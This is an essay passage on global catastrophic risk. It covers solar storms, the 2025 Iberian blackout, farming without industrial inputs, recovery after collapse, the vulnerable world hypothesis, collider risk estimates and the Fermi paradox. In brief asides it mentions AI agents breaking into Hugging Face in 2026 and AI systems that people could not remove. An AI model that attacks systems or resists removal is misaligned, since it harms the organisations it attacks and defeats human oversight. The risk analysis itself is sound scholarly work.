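| Moriña and colleagues | 0.46–1.88% | 4.5–17% |

The last column compounds the chance over ten decades, in the same way as the annual risk of nuclear war.

Experts disagree even more about the damage. In 2008, the engineer John Kappenman estimated that an extreme storm could put more than 300 large transformers in the United States at risk. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that the most likely serious result was a voltage collapse, which would cause a large blackout but leave most equipment intact. This happened in Quebec in March 1989, when a storm weaker than the Carrington event cut off power to about six million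 people. Most had power again after nine hours.

Large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. If factories delivered their first replacements after a year and then ten a month, replacing 300 would take three and a half years. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many transformers fail. Given the 26% chance of a storm in a century, a 5% chance that such a storm leaves several continents without reliable power for more than a year would make the overall chance 1.3% per century. A 50% chance of such damage would make it 13%. The 5% and 50% figures are only illustrative, but with a range this wide, better tests of transformers could narrow the estimate more than better counts of storms. The currents are usually strongest at high latitudes, which makes it less likely that every industrial region would lose its transformers at once.

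### What the Iberian blackout showed

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Voltage rose too high, protective systems disconnected generators, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and many mobile networks went down as their backup batteries ran out.

The grid was working again in Portugal by about midnight and in Spain by about four the next morning, less than 16 hours after the failure. Operators started hydroelectric plants that can run without outside power and brought in electricity from France and Morocco. They then reconnected the grid piece by piece, keeping supply and demand equal in each part.

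This is good evidence that engineers can restart a completely dead national grid quickly if the equipment is sound and neighbouring grids have power. We can infer little from it about recovery after a storm that destroys transformers or blacks out neighbouring grids as well. The automatic disconnections that spread the blackout also protected the machines, which is one reason the recovery was so fast.

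### Food without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much food farmers could grow if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. Besides solar storms, it lists as possible causes nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyber-attacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people would be afraid to go to work. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 make a coordinated attack by software easier to imagine, though they attacked a company and not a power grid.

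The study compares small areas of farmland around the world and calculates how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. It then removes those inputs in two phases. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but electric irrigation pumps have stopped. From the second year, all stocks are gone, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle.

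| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Yields eventually fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania but by only about 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use few of these inputs. Some areas in Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75%.

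By a rough calculation, if all food production fell by 45% from its 2010 level, about 1,570 kilocalories per person per day would remain, enough to give 82% of people the 1,911 assumed in the nuclear famine study. People could close much of the gap by eating grain that now goes to animals. Moving the food would be harder, because most people live in cities and most fuel pumps need electricity. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues, but if it stopped, people in cities could starve even while farms still had grain.

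The yield estimates could be wrong in either direction. The model leaves out modern seed varieties because good worldwide data do not exist, and this probably makes the losses look too small. It is also less reliable at very low yields, which matter most here, and it implies that rice would grow better without pesticides. On the other hand, it assumes that farmers do not change what they grow, so its figures are best read as losses before adaptation. One commentator in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* stresses that farm households respond to economic incentives. Many would presumably plant beans to restore nitrogen or hire people who had lost other work.

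The result would still be among the worst famines in history. But sunlight and rainfall would be unchanged, unlike in a nuclear winter, and each repaired power station or fertiliser plant would raise the next harvest.

### Danger from within the system

Researchers who study systemic risk argue that a global catastrophe can arise from the ordinary working of the world economy and its politics, as well as from an outside shock such as a solar storm. Companies that keep no spare stock undercut those that do. States build weapons because their rivals have them. Each choice may make sense to whoever makes it, but together these choices create hazards and remove the reserves that would contain them. The networks that connect companies and states can then turn a modest shock into a much larger one.

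These researchers add latent risk, a category that lists of hazards often miss. A latent risk does harm only after something else has gone wrong. For example, reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for decades, but if a war stopped the flights that replaced the particles, the suppressed warming would return within years, when people were least able to cope.

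Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, which helps assessors find them. Some are part of being human, such as the need to eat every day, and policy cannot remove them. Policy can address the other kinds. Some of these come from neglect, as when no one buys spare transformers, or from a mistaken action, such as a badly designed safety setting that shuts generators down too early. People create others deliberately, for example by hiding malicious software in a rival's power grid.

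According to the review *What could go wrong?*, researchers at the UN's disaster-risk office surveyed experts on 302 known hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe (*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, 2023).

| Group | Hazards | One way it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic aerosols | Cooling ruins harvests in several regions |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms | Illness keeps essential workers at home |
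| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radiation agents; infrastructure disruption; hazards from internet-connected devices | A blackout stops water, payments and fuel |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict | Fighting closes trade routes and ends cooperation |

Climate change and AI are not among the ten because the researchers treat them as drivers that affect many hazards at once. The ten tend to share the potential to grow exponentially, cross borders, get around established defences and erode trust.

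The list shows what could escalate but not how likely each hazard is to do so. It includes both algal blooms and nuclear war, although their chances of ending a civilisation are very different. Systemic-risk theory has a similar weakness. It explains why separate estimates for each hazard may be too low, but it rarely produces a number that later events could prove wrong. Its claims can be tested when someone measures how often one failure causes another, as engineers can do for power lines and economists for bank defaults.

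Orbital debris allows such a test. When satellites collide, the fragments can hit other satellites. If collisions produce fragments faster than air resistance removes them, k is above 1 and the cascade continues even without new launches. Researchers can track the larger pieces and estimate how close each orbit is to that point. Losing the most crowded orbits would damage navigation, communications and weather forecasting, but would not by itself end civilisation.

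### When connection helps

The links that spread failure can also be used to send help. Suppose ten countries each grow 100 units of food and need 90. If one loses half its harvest and cannot trade, it has only 50 units and faces famine. With trade, the ten countries together have 950 units and need only 900, so everyone can eat. If three lose half their harvests, the total falls to 850, and sharing it equally leaves every country about 6% short. Without trade, seven countries would have enough and three would be 44% short.

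Connection therefore protects people against shocks smaller than the group's spare capacity and spreads the effects of larger ones. Spreading a large shock still helps if governments share, because a 6% shortage everywhere is much easier to survive than a 44% shortage in three countries. If governments ban exports, the three countries are as badly off as if they had never traded, and perhaps worse off if years of cheap imports had led them to farm less.

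Markets can also replace lost supplies faster than many forecasters expect. Russian pipeline gas made up more than 40% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and about 8% in 2023. Europe bought gas by ship, burned other fuels and used less gas, and its grids kept working. But Pakistan could not match European prices for shipped gas and suffered long power cuts in 2022.

A cascade would end civilisation only if it caused damage faster than people could repair it on every inhabited continent, and none has come close. But the dense worldwide network of computers, finance and factories that hold little stock is only about 40 years old. Under the formula used for natural hazards, 40 years without a collapse shows only that the annual risk is below about 6%, so any argument that the risk is low has to rest on spare capacity, working substitutes and measured values of k.

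## Whether survivors could rebuild

Whether the survivors of a worldwide collapse could rebuild depends, in this order, on how many people survive and where, whether they can feed themselves once stored food runs out, what knowledge and tools remain, whether they can restart industry, and whether a second disaster strikes before they recover.

### Eighty million survivors

If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, slightly fewer than live in Germany today. The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to sustain themselves. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, puts it at 100 to 1,000, if the sexes are reasonably balanced. A summary of her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem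 unlikely to kill us all*, gives 300. Eighty million is 80,000 times the highest of these figures.

About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But those 350 had neighbours who grew food and made tools, so their history shows only that a small group can multiply. Rodriguez gives no comparable figure for how many people it takes to make steel or antibiotics, and that number could be far larger.

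She studied losses of 90% and 99.99%, but not 99%. She considers extinction within a generation "very unlikely" after a 90% loss and "fairly unlikely" after a 99.99% loss, which would leave 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Her argument relies on the number of separate groups. If 80 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 100,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,100. With 80,000 groups of 1,000, the chance would be practically zero.

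The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but Rodriguez acknowledges that they would be partly linked. If a disease that persisted in soil and animals had a 3% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 3%, however many groups there were. An assessor should therefore concentrate on dangers that all the groups share.

Location matters for the same reason. A single drought or war could kill everyone if the only survivors lived in one part of Australia. Fallout could reduce the habitable area, but not enough to crowd everyone together. In an extreme 1983 scenario with 10,000 megatons of nuclear explosions, about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land received enough fallout to kill any adult there. Rodriguez puts the US and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would reduce the share to 7.5% if fallout were proportional to explosive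 power.

### Food after the stores run out

Survivors could live for a time on goods left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez estimates that these would support several billion people for a few months to a year. A stock that could feed four billion people for six months could feed 80 million for 25 years, but much of it would spoil before then.

The supplies left for survivors also depend on how the other 99% die. A disease that killed them within weeks would leave the warehouses nearly full, but if they starved over two years, they would eat the stored food first.

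If 1% of people survived, there would be about 80 million survivors. Rodriguez cites an estimate that hunting and gathering could support only about 10 million people worldwide, so at least 70 million would need to get their food in other ways, mainly by farming. Traditional farming could support far more people, possibly three billion. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today. If 1% of them survived, 10 to 20 million people, or an eighth to a quarter of all survivors, would already know how to grow their own food.

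People without local knowledge can starve where others live well. When the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic, more than 100 fit and well-equipped men died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that she found a popular survival handbook containing almost all the information such explorers had lacked. But someone who has read about hunting may still be unable to catch an animal, and the surviving farmers are a better reason for optimism.

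### Knowledge and tools

Rodriguez continued the argument in an unfinished draft about technological stagnation, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She put the number of libraries worldwide at 2.6 million. About 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in those regions could last for centuries, so written knowledge is unlikely to disappear everywhere.

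Practical skills are easier to lose. People on one island in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans largely lost the Roman skill of building in concrete and did not recover it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing as an example.

Small populations lose skills more easily because most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a craft improves only when an occasional learner does better. If one learner in 100 surpasses the teacher, a region with 1,000 apprentices will have about ten who do, while a village with five has a 95% chance of having none.

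Surviving tools would make up for some of these losses. Craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screws, but anyone who finds one can use it to make more. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. He already knew the trade, however, so his success is better evidence that these materials are enough than that an untrained survivor could do the same.

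### Industry without easy coal

The dispute about restarting industry, which Haydn Belfield also discusses in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), is largely about fuel and ores. Miners usually take the easiest deposits first, so a new industrial society would have to begin with harder ones than Britain did. Rodriguez replies that a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. A lot of coal therefore still lies near the surface, but people without modern excavators might not be able to dig it out at anything like that rate, or move it to where they lived.

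Charcoal could replace some of the coal. If five tonnes of wood make one tonne of charcoal, and a hectare of woodland grows five tonnes of wood a year, replacing the roughly 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain produced in 1850 would take 50 million hectares. That is more than twice the area of Great Britain but only a little over 1% of the world's forests. Eighty million survivors would have enough wood, though they would struggle to transport it.

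Wind and water could provide electricity, but matching today's scale would take a great deal of building. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European uses about 40,000 a year, counting all forms of energy, so one mill would supply little more than one person.

Metals are less of a problem than fuel because cities contain huge amounts of refined steel and copper that survivors could melt down. Some other materials, such as sulphur, would be harder to replace. Sulphuric acid is important for making fertiliser and batteries, but miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, though this requires more chemistry.

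A shortage of resources may not be the main obstacle to rebuilding. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently once the climate had stabilised after the last ice age, but the Industrial Revolution began only once. Some historians argue that another attempt would probably succeed, because the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded invention. Industry spread from Britain so quickly that nobody can know whether another country would have industrialised independently.

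MacAskill also expects survivors to recover, although he worries that burning the accessible coal would make this harder. He gave Rodriguez guidance and feedback on her research, so their conclusions are not independent.

### How long recovery might take

Most past population declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Riris and colleagues estimated this from radiocarbon dates covering 30,000 years, as Florian Jehn describes in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). Societies that had suffered more frequent declines recovered faster, so a modern civilisation with little experience of them may recover more slowly.

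Europe's population eventually recovered from the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans. Some historians argue that the plague helped start the Industrial Revolution by leaving survivors with more land and higher wages, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found that these gains disappeared within a century. Europe's recovery is not a fair test of whether survivors could rebuild an advanced civilisation, because the plague destroyed no buildings or tools, most people already farmed, and churches, courts and governments continued to work. Losing 99% of the population would also be a much greater shock.

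The Americas lost an estimated 90% of their indigenous population after 1492, but they provide little evidence on whether survivors of a worldwide collapse could rebuild alone. Indigenous survivors kept many of their languages, crops and skills, but most could not rebuild their own states because Europeans had conquered them. Europeans also brought tools and institutions that later helped to industrialise the Americas. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have neither conquerors to stop them nor outsiders to supply technology.

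Jehn estimates how long people would take to rebuild if they had to start again as hunter-gatherers. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex states and 500 to industrialise, for a total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate combines typical cases from different places and assumes good conditions throughout. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level but is quite unsure whether they would get any further.

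Rodriguez is more optimistic about how quickly survivors could rebuild. She starts with an estimate that a farming society takes about 10,000 years to industrialise, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be the second time.

| Influence on recovery | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
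| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth through hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five multiplied | About 3 to 90 times |

She calls the largest factor, surviving institutions and values, "very speculative". Without it, recovery could be between about half and nine times as fast as the first time.

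With all five factors, Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did. She then calculates the chance that humanity would survive natural disasters for that long. At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance of lasting 3,700 years is e^(−3,700/870,000), or 99.6%. Across her range of recovery times, she estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

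Those odds depend on the assumption that people who survive long enough always rebuild, which the critics doubt. If there were a 20% chance that survivors never industrialised, the 99.6% would fall to about 80%. Rodriguez has become less optimistic since writing the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

### A second collapse

A recovery that takes thousands of years leaves time for another disaster. If serious setbacks came once every 1,000 years on average, the chance of getting through 5,000 years without one would be e^(−5), or less than 1%. Nuclear warheads or stored pathogens might also outlast the governments that guarded them. Rodriguez argues that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons and could not reach every scattered group. That is a good argument that the weapons would be unlikely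 to cause extinction, but a local war could still destroy the first region to rebuild.

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate repeated collapse and recovery, partly to study how often alien civilisations might be detectable. They measure a civilisation's duty cycle, the fraction of its total lifespan when it is technologically active. The simulation tracks the civilisation's technology, T, and stock of resources, R, year by year.

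- In an active year, T rises by a fixed amount and R falls by the depletion rate, δ.
- The civilisation collapses when R reaches zero. A random hazard can also cause a collapse in any active year, with probability h.
- In a collapse, only a fraction of T survives and R falls to zero.
- After a fixed number of dormant years, R returns to a fraction f of the original stock, and the civilisation becomes active again.

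The first scenario, S1, is an authoritarian society under resource stress, called "Big Brother is Watching". It starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so without random hazards its resources last 400 / 1.2 = 333 years. The society then lies dormant for 40 years and gets back 15% of its original stock, or 60 units, which last 50 years. It repeats this cycle of 40 dormant and 50 active years until the simulation ends after 1,000 years. By then it has been active for 333 + 7 × 50 = 683 years, a duty cycle of 68%.

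| Change to S1, without random hazards | Active years out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| Half the depletion rate | 880 |
| Twice the recovery fraction | 800 |
| Half the dormant period | 800 |

In the full simulation, S1 also has a 0.3% annual chance of a random collapse, and it collapses nearly ten times on average. Blanco and colleagues ran each of their ten futures 200 times with slightly different values. Seven of the ten collapsed in all 200 runs. The table shows seven futures that cover the whole range of duty cycles.

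| Future | Resources used per year | Average number of collapses | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Transhumanism | 0.1 | None in about two thirds of runs | 0.99 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Ouroboros | 1.3 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Restoration | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.57 |
| Living with the Land | 2.5 | 6.6 | 0.38 |

Blanco and colleagues found that the depletion rate and the recovery fraction generally mattered most, except in "Sword of Damocles", a high-risk technological society in which random hazards caused most collapses. The ranking depends partly on how widely they varied each value. In the simplified S1, for example, halving the dormant period helps exactly as much as doubling the recovery fraction.

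The results also depend heavily on how the researchers turned each story into numbers. They say their assumptions about recovery are "not based on empirical observation", and they inferred most of the other values from the stories. Two futures use no resources and face no hazards, so they cannot collapse and have perfect duty cycles. "Living with the Land" has the lowest duty cycle because it has the highest depletion rate, although the story describes a low-impact society.

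The simulation cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent, because every civilisation in it becomes active again after a dormant period. It also cannot test whether lost knowledge prevents recovery, because technology has no effect on resources or the length of dormancy. It can show how repeated collapses reduce active time, but its duty cycles are not forecasts.

### What would make a collapse unrecoverable

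A collapse could be unrecoverable if something blocked every group's attempts to rebuild for a very long time, such as a climate too hot or unstable for farming, an organism that kept destroying crops, or AI systems that people could not remove. A shortage of coal seems more likely to delay industry than to prevent it, since wood, rivers and scrap metal would remain. But Rodriguez doubts there would be enough resources to rebuild after repeated collapses, because each new industrial society would use up more of the accessible fuel.

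Luke Kemp is much more pessimistic. According to a summary of *Goliath's Curse*, past collapses usually benefited most of the population, but the next will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". The close links between modern economies are a good reason to expect a collapse to be global and swift, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be irreversible, because survivors could learn to live without those links.

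There is little research on recovery. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the 2021 interview, says that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Yet she reports spending ten hours or less on each part of her 2020 study for which she lists a time.

Suppose the 80 million survivors have a 99% chance of feeding themselves, a 95% chance of keeping enough knowledge and an 80% chance of restarting industry, each assuming the previous step succeeds. Their chance of rebuilding is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 75%. It would rise to 92% if the chance of restarting industry were 98%, and fall to 28% if that chance were 30%. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, which is too little evidence to rule out any of these three estimates for restarting industry.

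## Inventions not yet made and the absence of visible aliens

In 1930 nobody could have put nuclear winter or mirror bacteria on a list of threats to civilisation, and today's lists probably have gaps too. An assessor can't estimate the chance of a danger that nobody has described, but can still ask what would make a new invention dangerous, how far to trust experts who call it safe, and whether other civilisations seem to have survived their own inventions.

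### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

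Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough to build one. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. A few people would have destroyed cities, and survivors who rebuilt would have rediscovered the same weapon.

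The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and motives vary so much that some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means that at least 15% of humanity dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

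| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use a destructive weapon | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
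| 0 | A technology that seems worth using causes an accidental disaster | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The record of past inventions supports him on this. If humanity has made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball, the survival formula limits the chance per invention to 2.303/1,000, or 0.23%. The risk over the next 100 inventions could still be as high as 21%.

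Bostrom's urn is a poor model of invention in one respect, because people choose what to research and some inventions protect against others. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus can make the virus much less dangerous. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close again, so the order of inventions matters as well as which inventions are possible. His vulnerable world hypothesis includes no date by which a devastating invention must appear, so no number of safe inventions could refute it. Its threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, is well short of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Bostrom set it there because he wanted to know what would justify drastic preventive measures.

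### The case for surveillance, and against it

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping invention everywhere would be unrealistic, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

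Policing has to be extremely reliable to prevent a Type-1 disaster. If 100 million people could make a terrible weapon and one in a million of them wanted to use it, there would be 100 attackers. Police with a 99% chance of stopping each attacker would still have a 63% chance of missing at least one. To reduce that to 1%, they would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each. Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention exists.

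Critics often read Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a call for mass surveillance now. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, points out that Bostrom's claim is conditional. He thinks the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he also discusses the drawbacks.

One drawback of surveilling everyone is that it could make a government impossible to remove. For example, if surveillance cut the chance of devastation over a century from 10% to 1%, and one devastation in ten were unrecoverable, it would lower the chance of permanent loss by 0.9 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by more than that, it would make permanent loss more likely overall.

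Surveillance would also do little about a Type-0 accident, where nobody intends any harm. The case for narrower measures is much stronger. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. These measures would be worthwhile even if no possible invention would destroy civilisation by default.

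### Could a physics experiment destroy the Earth?

A Type-0 danger is hard to recognise because the people responsible think it is worth going ahead. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

The best-studied possible case is the particle collider, which smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened on Long Island, newspapers asked whether it could create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter". If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet could attract atomic nuclei and turn them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth. People also feared that a collider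 might create a black hole or trigger a collapse of the vacuum that would spread through space at the speed of light.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees had answered the fear that a collider could destroy the vacuum in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years, many at higher energies than any collider reaches. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, they would almost certainly have done so already. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how RHIC's defenders extended the argument to strangelets by pointing out that the Moon has survived countless cosmic-ray collisions.

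The comparison is inexact because a cosmic ray hits a lunar nucleus that is almost at rest, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and be less likely to react. In a collider, the beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet moving slowly. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, and the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. But the physicist Adrian Kent found a gap in this argument too, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Strangelets that lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth, yet almost none made in space would survive long enough to reach a star.

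### What the collider limits meant

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) compares the limits two groups published on the risk of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues wrote the laboratory's safety review and based their limits on the survival of the Moon. Kent multiplies each limit by the world population at the time, six billion, to get the expected number of deaths.

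| Limit | Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths if the risk were at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, more cautious | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues gave limits ten times higher and described even 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Dar and colleagues claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their limit of 1 in 500 million a year, running it that long could carry a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

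These figures are upper limits. Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, and it is exactly zero if current theory is right. To judge whether a limit is reassuring by itself, he asks whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. A 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone, multiplied by the world population at the time, gives 120 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so he argues that it should not accept that risk either. The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd", but it is a standard way to compare risks.

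Kent then derives a stricter standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which cap the annual risk of killing about five people at one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. He concedes that this limit could be too strict if the benefits of research are also counted. His stronger point is that people with no stake in the experiment should help decide what risk is acceptable before anyone calculates the actual risk.

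### When the safety argument may be wrong

As the fungus example showed, most of a very small risk can come from a possible error in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general rule:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

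Ord and colleagues look for errors in three places. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age without knowing about radioactive heat. The model may leave something out, as with the lithium in Castle Bravo. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The RHIC argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

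The RHIC safety case was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for observer selection. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. Experts can therefore miss a serious gap in a safety case, though filling it may not reveal a serious danger.

The rule's weak point is that the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is usually a guess. If that risk were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only two in a billion. A flaw in one argument for safety also leaves any other arguments intact, so assessors should not treat a mistake as if it made disaster likely. But the rule is decisive against claims of extremely low risk, because nobody can be sure enough of having made no mistake to justify them. For example, *Judicial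 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

The remedy is to add independent arguments. Mangano's study gives three reasons not to fear black holes from the collider. They should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got trapped in the Earth. If both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. If all three relied on an assumption that had a one in a million chance of being wrong, joint failure would be about a thousand times more likely, so reviewers should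 look for shared assumptions first. Ord and colleagues also recommend a second team whose job is to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

Ord and colleagues argue that taking tiny risks seriously does not rule out ordinary actions. They say that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. An experiment that creates new conditions is different because somebody can describe how it might go wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry about tiny probabilities has little bearing on AI, where the claimed chances of disaster are far from tiny.

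### Where is everybody?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, talking with colleagues about extraterrestrials, asked, "Where are they?" The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and by most estimates a civilisation could settle it in around ten million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that a Great Filter lies somewhere between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes this path as having many steps, at least one of them extremely improbable. That step could be behind us, such as the origin of life, or ahead of us, such as surviving our own technology.

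If a billion planets in the galaxy were suitable for life and only one in a billion got as far as we have, that would explain why we see no aliens. But if one in 1,000 got this far, a million civilisations would have reached our stage without any becoming visible. The filter would then lie ahead of us, and our own chance of becoming visible would probably be tiny.

Such a filter would also have to work almost every time. If 99% of a million civilisations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. Most of the hazards on Earth are therefore poor candidates, because it is hard to see why nuclear war or climate change would end nearly every civilisation.

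AI is also a poor explanation for the absence of visible aliens. If AI systems replaced their makers, then gathered energy and settled other planets, they would be as visible as the civilisation they had replaced. AI could explain the absence only if such systems nearly always died out, stayed hidden or never expanded. The absence is therefore not evidence that AI usually destroys its makers, nor is it evidence that AI is safe, since perhaps no other civilisation has ever built it.

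### Carrying the uncertainty through

The usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, is the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

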